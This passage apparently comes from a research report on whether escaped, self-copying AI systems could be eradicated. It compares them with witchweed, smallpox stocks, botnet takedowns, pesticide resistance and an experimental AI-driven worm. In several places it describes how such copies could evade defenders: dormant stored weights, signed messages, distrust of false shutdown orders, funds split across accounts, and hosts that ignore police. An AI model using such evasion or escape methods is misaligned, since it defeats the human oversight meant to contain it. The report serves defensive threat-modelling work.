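Even a small dormant stock can sustain a population. *A Game of Life with dormancy* (Nevermann, Gros and Lennon, 2025) adds a dormant state to a well-known computer model in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. On a small grid, populations without dormancy lasted 500 steps or less on average. When dormant cells had a 40 percent chance of surviving each step, populations lasted at least 25,000 steps. Few cells were dormant at any time, and most were dormant only briefly. The model is much too simple to predict anything about AI, but it shows that occasional restarts can be enough to keep a population going.

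Stored files are harder to eradicate than seeds because they hardly decay and stay on the disk after someone runs them, whereas a seed leaves the seed bank when it sprouts. Suppose defenders have removed every running copy of an AI, but 100 stored files remain, each with a 1 percent chance per year that somebody starts it. The chance of at least one restart in the first year is 63 percent. At the doubling time used earlier, a restart that nobody noticed for a month would grow to about 1,000 copies. Even if defenders traced and deleted each file after its first use, it would take more than 450 years for the expected number of remaining files to fall below one.

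### Witchweed in the Carolinas

Witchweed is a parasitic plant from Africa and Asia that attaches to the roots of maize, sorghum and other grasses and takes their water and nutrients. WSSA's *50-Year War Against Witchweed May Be Nearing Its Final Skirmish* (2010) recounts that a graduate student from India, who knew the weed from home, spotted it in the Carolinas in 1955. According to *Witchweed*, by the US agriculture department's plant and animal health service (APHIS), Congress has funded an eradication programme since 1957. APHIS runs it with the two states. Inspectors map the infested fields, restrict what may leave them, and kill the plants before they can seed.

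Witchweed seeds are as fine as dust, and one plant can produce 50,000. They can survive in the soil for up to 15 years. APHIS's *Witchweed Eradication Program in North and South Carolina* (2020) explains that a seed sprouts in response to chemicals from the roots of a suitable host. A farmer who switches to a crop that witchweed cannot live on therefore stops it from reproducing but also leaves its seeds dormant. So crews inject ethylene gas into the soil, which makes the seeds sprout, and the seedlings die because they have no host.

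APHIS's *PPQ 2025 Annual Report* lists 2,530 acres (about 1,000 hectares) of land regulated for witchweed, down from 440,226, but most of that reduction of more than 99 percent happened long ago. In 2010 the programme's national manager, Alan Tasker, said it was already 99 percent of the way to eradication, with about 2,000 infested acres left. By the end of 2015 the infested area was 1,140 acres. APHIS's *2024 Witchweed Regulated Area* (2024) shows about 1,182 infested acres in July 2024, and another 1,349 that inspectors were still checking to confirm that no live seeds remained. In the 2025 financial year inspectors surveyed more than 20,000 acres and found four that were newly infested or infested again.

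Stopping those surveys would save money, but other weeds show the risk. *A Weibull distribution-based method for estimating seed longevity in Solanum rostratum* estimates that the seeds of that invasive weed last about 10 years, and warns that the weed comes back when managers relax because the ground looks clear. Tasker also knew of parasitic weed seeds that had lain in an unplanted field for 50 years and sprouted as soon as someone planted a host crop. If witchweed seeds can occasionally survive that long, 15 years of checking is too short.

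Hardware controls would have the same drawback as changing the crop. An escaped AI that could not get GPUs would stop multiplying, but its stored copies would remain and could be run again once the controls lapsed. Defenders have no equivalent of ethylene, because a stored file does not respond to any signal.

### Smallpox in the freezer

In the summer of 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught the disease at the University of Birmingham in England and died. A laboratory in her building was studying the virus, but how it reached her is still disputed.

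Two laboratories are now internationally authorised to keep the smallpox virus, one in Atlanta and one in Novosibirsk, Russia. WHO must inspect both every two years, and it last inspected the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026. In 1996 the world's governments decided to destroy the stocks in June 1999, but the laboratories still hold them, and WHO still describes this as temporary. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, governments again endorsed keeping the virus in 2024, for research on smallpox and the related disease mpox.

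Smallpox has been eradicated even though some laboratory stocks of the virus remain viable. Governments guard these stocks, which is practical because only two are known and both have staff, locks and inspectors, but this does nothing about any undeclared stocks.

### The influenza strain that came back

The H1N1 type of influenza disappeared from people in 1957, when another type displaced it. In May 1977 it reappeared in northeast China, then spread through the Soviet Union and around the world. It mostly infected people under about 20, who had never been exposed to it and had no immunity.

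*The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977* describes how scientists found that the virus spreading that year was very similar to a sample from 1950. Influenza mutates quickly, so a strain that had been spreading since 1950 should have accumulated 27 years of changes. Most scientists now assume that a laboratory had kept the 1977 strain frozen, although nobody has identified which one.

Researchers also disagree about how it got out. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the return to a laboratory accident and notes that many samples were sensitive to temperature, a trait typical of weakened strains developed for live vaccines. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* allows for either a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial. The virus had probably been spreading for about a year before anyone detected it,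 so it is hard to say where it started. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a WHO meeting in April 1976 had heard of plans for live vaccines based on another H1N1 strain and urged extreme caution.

*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* accepts that a leak is possible but argues that the origin is unknown, because no institution has admitted to one and one of the virus's genes is closer to a strain from 1947. The lack of an admission is weak evidence, since an institution that had started a pandemic would have good reason to hide it. The mixed genes could have arisen in nature or in a laboratory. A natural explanation also has to account for the missing mutations, which suggest that the virus was inactive for most of those years.

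Stocks can also spread by mistake. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received test kits that accidentally included H2N2, a type of flu that had replaced H1N1 in 1957 and had since disappeared from people. Health authorities had to ask all the laboratories to destroy their samples.

### A published sequence as a stock

Destroying every sample may not be enough either. Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, may be extinct in nature, and the only known specimen was unavailable to researchers. Noyce, Lederman and Evans, who wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, made live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA using the published genetic sequence (*Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*, 2018). *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* puts the cost at about $100,000 and the time at about six months.

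Many people had thought such a large virus could not be made this way. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* says the approach would probably work for smallpox too, and describes how governments and DNA suppliers responded by considering stricter checks on orders. Those checks apply when someone tries to turn genetic information into a virus. Chip locks and customer checks at hosting companies would apply at the equivalent point for AI, when someone tries to run a model file.

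A weights file takes even less work to use than a genetic sequence, because anyone with the right hardware can load it in minutes. Someone who had only the published training method would have to pay for the training again and would end up with a different set of weights.

### Open-weight models and stolen ones

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that nobody can recall all existing copies of a model once its weights are public. Hosting sites can remove the model, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b. There are probably far fewer stored copies than downloads, because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly.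 Nobody counts the stored copies, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers have no central point from which to observe downloaded copies.

Some people preserve copies deliberately. LibreAGI is a members-only site for sharing models over BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another's computers. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, counted 33 entries on November 30, totalling about 936 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary disk. In 23 of them, someone had altered the model so that it no longer refuses requests. Thirty are from the Qwen family, as were the models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiment. Another site, Pirate Face, advertises models that "can never be taken down".

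Farmers don't collect witchweed seeds to save the species, but LibreAGI's members do collect model files to preserve them. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy is left, so a campaign to delete a model could make people more eager to keep it. They have lawful reasons to keep copies. All the original files in LibreAGI's catalogue were still on Hugging Face in December, and members want a back-up in case they disappear.

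A stolen closed model is a much better target for eradication while the thief keeps it private. The table shows the chance of finding every hidden copy, assuming that investigators are equally likely to find each one and that finding one doesn't change their chance of finding the others.

| Hidden copies | 90% chance of finding each | 99% chance of finding each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
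| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.004% |

Real searches are not independent, because one raid may turn up several disks or a list of everyone who received the file. That would improve investigators' odds of finding every copy if only a small group of thieves had the file, but they would still not know how many copies there had been. If a thief posted the file publicly, the closed model would become as hard to remove as an open one.

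A stored copy may become less dangerous with time, because owners will have patched some of the flaws it could exploit and defenders will have better models. But hardware also gets cheaper, so a model that needs a data centre today might run in an ordinary office in ten years, where fewer people would notice it. If governments have dismantled their defences by then, an old model could spread for the same reason that an old influenza strain did in 1977.

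### Telling unauthorised copies from lawful ones

Witchweed is unwelcome in any American field, so an inspector who finds it knows what to do, but someone who finds an open-weight model on a disk does not know whether to remove it. All 33 entries in LibreAGI's catalogue had the same hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) as the public originals, which means that the files were almost certainly identical. The copy that an escaped AI leaves on a server could likewise match the one that the company's own engineers downloaded.

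Whether a copy is unauthorised depends on who put it there and what it is doing. Investigators can look at the account that installed it, the harness, the instructions and any notes from earlier copies, but a stored file may come with none of these.

Searching by hash also misses altered copies, because changing a single number in the weights changes the hash. Researchers have developed ways to compare the weights themselves. *modelDNA* (2026) cites at least ten papers showing that signs of a model's ancestry survive further training, merging with another model, or rounding to fewer bits. Such tools would be useful on Hugging Face, which hosts 2.9 million model repositories, because more than 60 percent of models there have no documented parent. But the tools need to read the weights, so they don't work on encrypted files. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which introduces one such method,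 cautions that shared ancestry does not by itself prove ownership or wrongdoing.

Even a good test of authorisation would produce many false alarms. Suppose there are a million lawful copies of a model and 100 unauthorised ones, and a test correctly classifies 99 percent of each. It flags 99 unauthorised copies and 10,000 lawful ones, so about 99 percent of the copies it flags are lawful. The test is simpler for a closed model, because any copy outside the places its developer has approved is suspect.

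A dispute over Chinese open-weight models gives some idea of how long removal might take when owners cooperate. The foreword to a congressional report on the models, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, says that replacing an AI model "can take months of work". It adds that tracing modified versions is far harder than locating equipment, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. The foreword also says that removing earlier foreign technology took several years and cost billions. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) instead reported those figures as the investigation's warning about removing the AI models from American companies.

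Those months are how long it takes to replace a model in a working product when a company can ask its own engineers what it is running. The company can replace the model without deleting the old file.

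## Botnet takedowns: what is seized, what is cleaned and what comes back

An infected machine in a botnet has to contact other computers for orders, unlike a stored model file. Police and security companies use those contacts to find the machines, cut them off from the operator and sometimes delete the malware. They have become good at cutting machines off, but the gangs behind the four best-known botnets described below were all active again within a year.

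### The steps of a takedown

| Step | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the network | Investigators learn which servers send orders and roughly how many machines receive them | Machines that are offline or that investigators cannot reach |
| Getting legal authority | Courts allow investigators to seize servers, redirect traffic or change victims' machines | Servers and machines in countries where the orders have no force |
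| Seizing command servers and domain names | The operator can no longer send orders | The malware on every machine, and any back-up channel |
| Redirecting machines to a sinkhole | Defenders can see which machines are infected and warn their owners | The malware, still installed |
| Removing the malware | Machines that receive the uninstall command are clean | Machines that miss the command, and other malware on the ones that receive it |
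| Arresting the operators | The people who could rebuild the botnet are out of action | Partners who are still free and have the code |

Mapping can miss most of a botnet. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared two ways of mapping botnets whose infected machines pass messages to each other. A crawler contacts one machine, requests its list of other machines' addresses, and contacts those in turn. A sensor poses as an infected machine and waits for others to contact it. In 24 hours, crawlers found 22,351 addresses in a botnet called Sality, while a sensor found 912,090. Crawlers miss machines not on any other machine's list, and they cannot check the many behind home routers and firewalls.

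The legal authority investigators need depends on what they want to do. A court can let them redirect a botnet's traffic without touching the victims' computers. Deleting software from those computers is more intrusive, and American investigators have obtained specific court orders to do it.

The seizures and the redirection have to happen at almost the same time, because an operator who still controls one server can use it to send every infected machine to a new one.

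### Why central control is a weakness

Seizing a command server takes about the same work whether it controls a thousand machines or a million. Defenders don't have this advantage against rats or weeds, where a larger population takes more work to remove.

Botnet operators responded to takedowns by removing the central server. In the resulting peer-to-peer botnets, each infected machine keeps a list of others and passes orders on to them. Security researchers routinely tracked and blocked the servers of Zeus, a family of programs that steal banking passwords. A peer-to-peer version, which became known as GameOver Zeus, appeared in September 2011. *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here* (Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues, 2013) found GameOver Zeus fundamentally harder to disable than its predecessors.

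A peer-to-peer botnet is still vulnerable because its machines have to accept information from unknown machines. Defenders can add the addresses of their own servers, called a sinkhole, to the infected machines' lists of peers and overwrite the other entries, so that the machines contact only the sinkhole. Rossow and colleagues built a prototype of this attack and found that it could work on GameOver Zeus, but only temporarily. A machine that had received no update for seven days would try a set of built-in addresses and, if those failed, web domains from a list of 1,000 that changed every week. The operators also signed their commands cryptographically, so defenders could not forge one to uninstall the malware.

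By 2014 the Gameover Zeus botnet had between 500,000 and a million machines, according to estimates in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The FBI put the losses at more than $100 million. *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks for the Gameover Zeus* gives the order of events. On May 7, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied important servers in Kyiv and Donetsk. On May 19, prosecutors in Pittsburgh obtained sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian they described as an administrator of the botnet. On May 28, a court authorised the redirection of the botnet's traffic under laws against fraud and illegal interception.

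Police then seized servers in seven countries over a weekend, while a team in the United States and The Hague redirected the infected machines. The operators fought back in real time but lost control of more than 300,000 machines. Six weeks later, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all the active machines were contacting only the court-approved server.

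The network was taken over despite its peer-to-peer design, although this required far more preparation than seizing one server. The takeover did not stop the gang. Keizer reported that the security firm SecureWorks had found the gang sending out new malware since at least July 10. The new version relied more on central servers. Bogachev was still free, although the United States had asked Russia to act against him.

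### Emotet, QakBot and Lumma

| Botnet | Takedown | Machines counted | What defenders did | Active again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | May–June 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million (estimate) | Redirected the machines | July 2014, with new malware |
| Emotet | January 2021 | 1.6 million over nine and a half months | Cut the machines off, then uninstalled the malware in April | November 2021 |
| QakBot | August 2023 | 700,000 over four years | Uninstalled the malware where they could | December 2023 |
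| Lumma | May 2025 | 394,000 over two months | Cut the machines off | Within weeks |

Emotet spread through e-mail attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected machines to other criminals. Police took over its several hundred servers from the inside, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that police replaced the malware on the seized servers with a file of their own, which infected machines downloaded at their next scheduled Emotet update. The file cut each machine off from the operators but left in place any other malware Emotet had installed.

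On April 25, 2021, police uninstalled Emotet from all the machines they could reach, but the botnet returned that November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes how another botnet, TrickBot, installed new copies of Emotet on machines it already controlled. Emotet had earlier installed TrickBot in the same way, so Emotet may have infected some of those machines first. In disease terms, TrickBot was a reservoir that the campaign had not treated.

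The new Emotet was smaller. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence of One of the* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines in less than four months. The monthly rate was roughly a fifth of what it had been before the takedown, although the two counts come from different sources.

The FBI removed QakBot directly from infected machines by redirecting the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent them a command to download an uninstaller, as SC Media reported. Officials said they had found more than 700,000 infected computers. But Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) shows that this number came from the operators' records of infections since July 2019. Many of those machines had probably been cleaned or thrown away long before the takedown. The FBI cleaned tens of thousands of machines, according to Krebs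 on Security (2023).

Less than four months later, Microsoft noticed a new QakBot e-mail campaign. By May 2025 the malware was active enough for police to target it again.

Microsoft did much of the work in taking down Lumma, a password stealer that its developers rented out. According to the company's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*, a court in Georgia let it seize or block about 2,300 domains, while the Justice Department seized Lumma's central command structure. Microsoft then redirected some 1,300 domains to its sinkholes. By July, the security firm Trend Micro was seeing about as many Lumma attacks as before the takedown.

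Botnets stayed inactive for longer after the malware was uninstalled than after redirection, at least in the cases of Emotet and QakBot, but four cases are too few to show that uninstalling it caused the difference. In all four, people who still had the code and the customers resumed operations.

### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have carried out a series of takedowns called Operation Endgame, which targets the malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to a network. In the first phase, police arrested four people, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domains (Fortune, 2024).

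A year later, police took down about 300 more servers and issued arrest warrants for 20 people. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* says that this second phase was partly aimed at groups that had re-emerged after the first. Riehle (2025), in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, lists QakBot and TrickBot among the second phase's targets. In November 2025, police took down another 1,025 servers, a week after Greek police arrested the main suspect behind one of the targeted programs.

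The action in June 2026 covered 326 servers and 142 domains. Police also cleaned 14,971 websites that had been infecting visitors through fake browser updates. One of the three targets was StealC, a password stealer. In November, police took down 235 more servers, 102 of which were StealC servers (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Either police had missed these 102 servers in June or the operators had set them up since.

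The five phases add up to almost 2,000 servers. That total measures how much work the police did. It is a poor measure of how much malware remains, just as the number of goats shot on an island doesn't show how many are left.

Operation Endgame's organisers mostly aim to make crime slower and more expensive, so it would be unfair to call the operation a failure because the malware returns. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft raises posse to target dangerous Lumma malware* reports that Microsoft's Steven Masada described the aim of the Lumma takedown in similar terms. Besides targeting servers, police in Operation Endgame used a seized database to trace one botnet's customers, shut down cryptocurrency exchanges that criminals used, and in June 2026 restricted the use of cryptocurrency worth €41 million ($47 million).

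### Measuring what a takedown changes

GameOver Zeus is one of the few botnets with public counts of infections after a takedown. CRN's *DOJ* cites Justice Department figures showing that the number of infected machines fell 31 percent, from 200,407 in early June 2014 to 137,863 on July 7. If that rate had continued, the number would have halved about every two months, compared with about 18 months for Conficker.

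Internet providers warned customers during that month, and the department credited the providers and the victims with the decline. Without a comparison group, the figures can't show whether their efforts caused it. Owners clean or replace infected machines even when nobody warns them, and before the takedown, new infections replaced the ones that were lost. Rossow and colleagues saw up to 25,000 new GameOver Zeus infections a day in 2012. If the takedown stopped most new infections, the total would have fallen even without the warnings.

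A better test of whether the warnings helped would compare customers who received one with similar customers who did not, or infections in countries that had joined the clean-up with those in countries that had not yet joined. To find out whether a takedown reduces crime overall, researchers would also have to follow the criminals who rented the botnet, because they can switch to another one.

The GameOver Zeus figures show that taking a botnet away from its operators does not clean the infected machines. After about five weeks, the operators had lost control of nearly all the active machines, but more than two-thirds of the machines were still infected. The sinkhole had to keep running because infected machines that lost contact with it might have resumed searching for commands elsewhere.

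### PlugX and cleaning from a distance

The removal of PlugX in 2024 came closer to eradication, at least on the machines that it reached. PlugX is a spying tool, and one version, which the US government attributes to hackers working for China, spreads on USB drives. In September 2023, the French security firm Sekoia paid $7 to take over the internet address of a command server that the hackers no longer held. Over six months, about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day.

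PlugX has a built-in self-delete command, and whoever held the server's address could send it to any infected machine that made contact. Sekoia let each country decide whether to send the command, because doing so meant changing software on other people's computers.

French police began the clean-up in July 2024 under the authority of the Paris prosecutor. About ten countries eventually took part, and Sekoia sent the command to roughly 5,500 addresses. In the United States, the FBI worked with the French and obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. Before using the command, the FBI tested that it did not affect anything else on the machine. By the time the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from 4,258 computers and networks.

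About 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, ten times the number of machines cleaned. Changing addresses and machines no longer in use may explain much of the gap. Worldwide, the operations probably did not clean most infected machines, because most countries had not authorised a clean-up.

The command also could not reach a computer that was offline or on an isolated network. The American operation did not clean USB drives, so an infected drive could later reinfect a cleaned computer. Sekoia had worked out a way to clean drives that were plugged in, but using it would have altered people's storage devices too and carried a greater risk of damaging their files.

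### Which steps would work on self-copying AI

If every copy of an escaped AI ran its own model and chose its own actions, there would be no command server to seize, and defenders might have to stop each copy separately. An infected machine that the GameOver Zeus takedown missed could do little without orders, but a single missed AI copy could rebuild the whole population.

Some AI populations would be less independent. If one server directed the copying, as in Zhou and Freeman's test, defenders could seize that server. If the programs on infected machines relied on a commercial model, the company that runs the model could cut them off by closing the account.

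Copies that coordinate also need somewhere to exchange messages. Defenders who took over that place could record which machines connected to it, as they do with a sinkhole. They would first have to find the back-up channels, as they did with GameOver Zeus, and the copies might create new channels, as OpenAI's agents did.

If copies acted on one another's messages, defenders who controlled those messages might use a false one to persuade the copies to shut down or reveal where they were running. The copies could guard against this by signing their messages, as the operators of GameOver Zeus did. They might also disbelieve a suspicious message, whereas ordinary malware follows any order in the right format.

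Remote cleaning would be much harder. Defenders could remove Emotet, QakBot and PlugX because the malware accepted new files or a delete command from its server. An AI copy might not do either. Without such a feature, the owner or hosting company would have to wipe the machine, or defenders would have to break into it. Rossow and colleagues discuss breaking in through flaws in the malware, which people generally considered unethical at the time because it could damage the victim's computer. The software that connects an AI model to a machine might have similar flaws, but a court would have to approve a more intrusive search than it did for PlugX.

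An escaped AI may have no operator to arrest, though this could also help defenders. Emotet and QakBot returned because people outside the infected machines still had the code and wanted to continue the business. Without such backers, an escaped AI could return after its last running copy had stopped only if someone started a stored copy. If a person had released the AI deliberately, arresting them could prevent another release but would not stop the copies already running.

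Cutting off money and services looks more promising against copies that rent their hardware. At the prices in Palisade's experiment, $47 million would rent a GPU for each of a thousand copies of a small model for about three to five years. If the copies kept their money in one place, freezing it would stop them all when their prepaid time ran out. If they divided it among many accounts, they would lose only the accounts that investigators found.

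Domain registrars, e-mail providers and software repositories can also refuse service, as the Python repository did when it removed Mythos 5's malicious package. These measures would not stop a copy that needed no outside account, and they would have less effect on copies that used hosting companies willing to ignore the police.

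## Replicators that adapt: evolution, human operators and AI

The gangs behind Emotet and GameOver Zeus rebuilt their networks after the takedowns, and an escaped AI might change its methods without human help. The smallpox virus could do neither. A sceptic might say that every successful eradication was of something that could not plan, so we can learn little about an AI from these successes.

The record is mixed on how much planning helps. Mosquitoes cannot plan, but they outlasted a worldwide campaign to stop them from spreading malaria, while Conficker's creators planned carefully and still lost control of their worm.

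Some replicators do not adapt. Every copy of a worm like Slammer has the same code, so a defence that stops one copy stops them all. Living things adapt by natural selection, as individuals that happen to survive a countermeasure pass on whatever protected them. Malware can adapt when its operator studies a countermeasure and redesigns the program. An AI that could plan might redesign itself without an operator.

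A replicator can last for years without adapting. *MoZombie* (2026) examines Mozi, a botnet of internet-connected devices. In late 2023, somebody sent the devices an update meant to dismantle the botnet. More than two years later, Mozi was still spreading, although nobody maintained it any more.

### Mosquitoes, rats and poison

Suppose 10 rats in a population of 100,000 carry a gene that protects them from a poison, and each round of poisoning kills 99 percent of the others. The first round leaves about 1,000 ordinary rats and the 10 resistant ones. If the survivors breed back to 100,000 in the same proportions after each round, about 1,000 rats are resistant before the second round and about half the population is resistant before the third. The third round then kills only about half the rats, and nearly all the survivors are resistant. The example assumes that resistance has no drawbacks,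 but it shows how a poison that works almost perfectly at first can soon fail.

DDT was the first insecticide that stayed active for months on the walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* dates its use against mosquitoes to 1946. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, report that the first resistant mosquitoes appeared five years later, in Greece in 1951. Farmers also used DDT, which exposed mosquitoes breeding in their fields. In Vietnam, according to *Absence of knockdown resistance suggests metabolic resistance in the main malaria vectors*, resistance took about 20 years to appear.

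Supporters of a worldwide malaria campaign used the early resistance as an argument for starting quickly, before DDT stopped working. This was reasonable, because resistance cannot spread if transmission has ended. But after governments approved the campaign in 1955, its organisers assumed that they needed no further research and tried to prevent local staff from departing from the central plan. They did not recognise that some areas had special problems until the mid-1960s, after researchers confirmed that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding the insecticide.

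Resistance was one of several reasons the campaign failed, and its planners largely did not adapt as the mosquitoes changed. The campaign also had no workable plan for tropical Africa, and the United States, its main international funder, stopped contributing to its special account in 1963.

Switching to another insecticide helps for a while. Sri Lanka replaced DDT with malathion in 1975. *Multiple insecticide resistance mechanisms involving metabolic changes and insensitive target sites* describes how the mosquitoes then became resistant to malathion too, and the country moved to a third group of insecticides. *Mapping the Insecticide Resistance Landscape of Malaria Vectors in Odisha, India (1993–2024)* reports that one of the state's main malaria mosquitoes resists DDT in all 26 districts covered, and that some populations of it resist three insecticides.

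Rats took slightly longer than the Greek mosquitoes to become resistant. Pest controllers began using warfarin and similar anti-clotting poisons in about 1950. British researchers detected resistant brown rats in 1958 and resistant house mice a few years later, according to *Adaptative evolution of the Vkorc1 gene in Mus musculus domesticus*. Chemists then developed stronger poisons of the same type. Resistance to some of these also appeared soon after their introduction, as Rost, Pelz and colleagues (2009) note in *Novel mutations in the VKORC1 gene of wild rats and mice*.

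But resistance does not always spread. Yu, Toledo and colleagues tested mice and rats from cities in the northeastern United States (*Distribution and frequency of Vkorc1 polymorphisms in house mice and Norway rats*, 2026). At least 69 percent of the mice had mutations known to protect them from these poisons. Only 2 percent of the rats had any mutation that altered the protein the poisons act on, and nobody knows whether that mutation protects them.

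Resistance can also fade when the poisoning stops. On one English farm, the frequency of the resistance gene fell from 80 to 33 percent in 18 months. Resistance can put rats at a disadvantage, and those of one resistant laboratory strain need more than ten times the usual amount of vitamin K in their food.

Brodifacoum, the poison used on South Georgia, is one of the stronger ones that chemists developed in response to resistance. The team treated each block of the island in a single season and aimed to leave no survivors, so resistance had almost no chance to evolve. It has far more chance in a city that poisons some of its rats every year. Repeated, incomplete campaigns against an escaped AI might carry a similar risk if its copies differed from one another.

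### The Conficker contest

Conficker's authors responded to countermeasures within days or weeks. Every day, infected machines used the date to calculate the same list of 250 web addresses, and tried them in search of new instructions. The authors could calculate the list too, and needed to register only one address on it. Researchers worked out the calculation from the worm's code, so they knew the addresses in advance, but they had to block all of them.

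Defenders had recently tried this against Srizbi, a spam botnet. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the security firm FireEye kept Srizbi's operators out for about two weeks. FireEye could not afford to keep registering domain names, and the operators regained control of the botnet.

The campaign against Conficker nearly ran into the same problem. A second version of the worm, released in December 2008, used a separate list of 250 domain names. By late January, a small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the price of doing this commercially at thousands of dollars a day. In early February, the companies that run domain endings such as .com agreed to block the names themselves. On February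 12, Microsoft announced the joint effort and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's creators.

Within eight days, researchers had found a version that could be updated without contacting any of the listed names, which the Rendon Group says was apparently a first response to the blocking. By March 4, they had found another that would start generating 50,000 names a day across 110 domain endings on April 1. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) quotes analysts who called this version "a direct retort" to the blocking. If defenders missed one name in a thousand, they would miss one of the original 250 daily names about every four days, but 50 of the new ones every day. They also had less than a month to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to block the names, and some registries would not block anything without a court order.

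The longer list made things harder for the worm's authors too, because each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day. One unblocked name would reach about 1 percent of the machines in a day, and reaching half of them would take about 69 names. But the new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, which made the names less important. Some members of the Working Group suspected that the list was mainly meant to waste their time.

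The defenders made two small mistakes in March, and the worm's authors moved nearly a million machines to the new version. In April they used some of those machines to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. The program was set to remove itself on May 3. After that, the worm stopped changing. In November, Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) reported that the defenders were still blocking or registering all 50,000 domain names a day.

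Nobody has established why Conficker's authors stopped. A researcher quoted by Dark Reading thought they had abandoned the botnet by May, and other experts told the site that the authors could not use it without attracting too much attention. Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, summarises a similar explanation by the journalist Mark Bowden, who says most experts now believe that Ukrainian criminals built Conficker for theft and that it grew so large that it became "too hot to use". The blocking probably helped, but the Rendon Group says the author did not seem to have tried very hard.

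The defenders' success is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Their opponents may have stopped because they feared arrest or saw no safe way to make money. Asghari and colleagues report that in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus business, which had taken in $72 million. An escaped AI might have neither reason to stop, and there may be nobody behind it to arrest.

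Adaptation also does little to explain why Conficker still exists. The new version had the most defences against removal, but it shrank first, from over a million infected addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. This was perhaps because its creators had designed it to update infected machines and not to find new ones. Infections with the older versions had levelled off at several million, and these versions lasted because owners did not clean their machines.

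The table compares how long it took for an answer to each countermeasure to appear.

| Replicator | Kind of adaptation | Countermeasure | Time to first known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | None | Patches and traffic blocks | No answer |
| Malaria mosquitoes | Selection | DDT | 5 years in Greece, about 20 in Vietnam |
| Brown rats | Selection | Warfarin and similar poisons | About 8 years |
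| Conficker | Redesign by its authors | Blocking names in advance | 4 to 8 days after the public announcement |

### A worm that chooses its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that does part of an operator's job. They built it around an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, but this one examined each machine and chose an attack to suit it.

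The test network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, Windows computers and smaller connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, with nobody guiding it, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8 percent of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

The worm also exploited flaws made public after the model's training ended, once the researchers gave it access to published information about them. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws. If it succeeded at most once per machine in each run, it took over these machines 41 times out of a possible 45. Patching one flaw would not have stopped this worm, and it could exploit a newly announced flaw until owners installed the patch.

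Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from mistakes in the model's code. The worm did as well as it did because other copies tried again. The researchers had also given it special tools for the copying step, which had often failed without them.

The conditions also favoured the worm in other ways. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Every machine could reach every other. In the main runs, all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs, so they did not have to get the model working on each new GPU machine. The researchers tested that step separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. They deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and a monitoring system could recognise its traffic.

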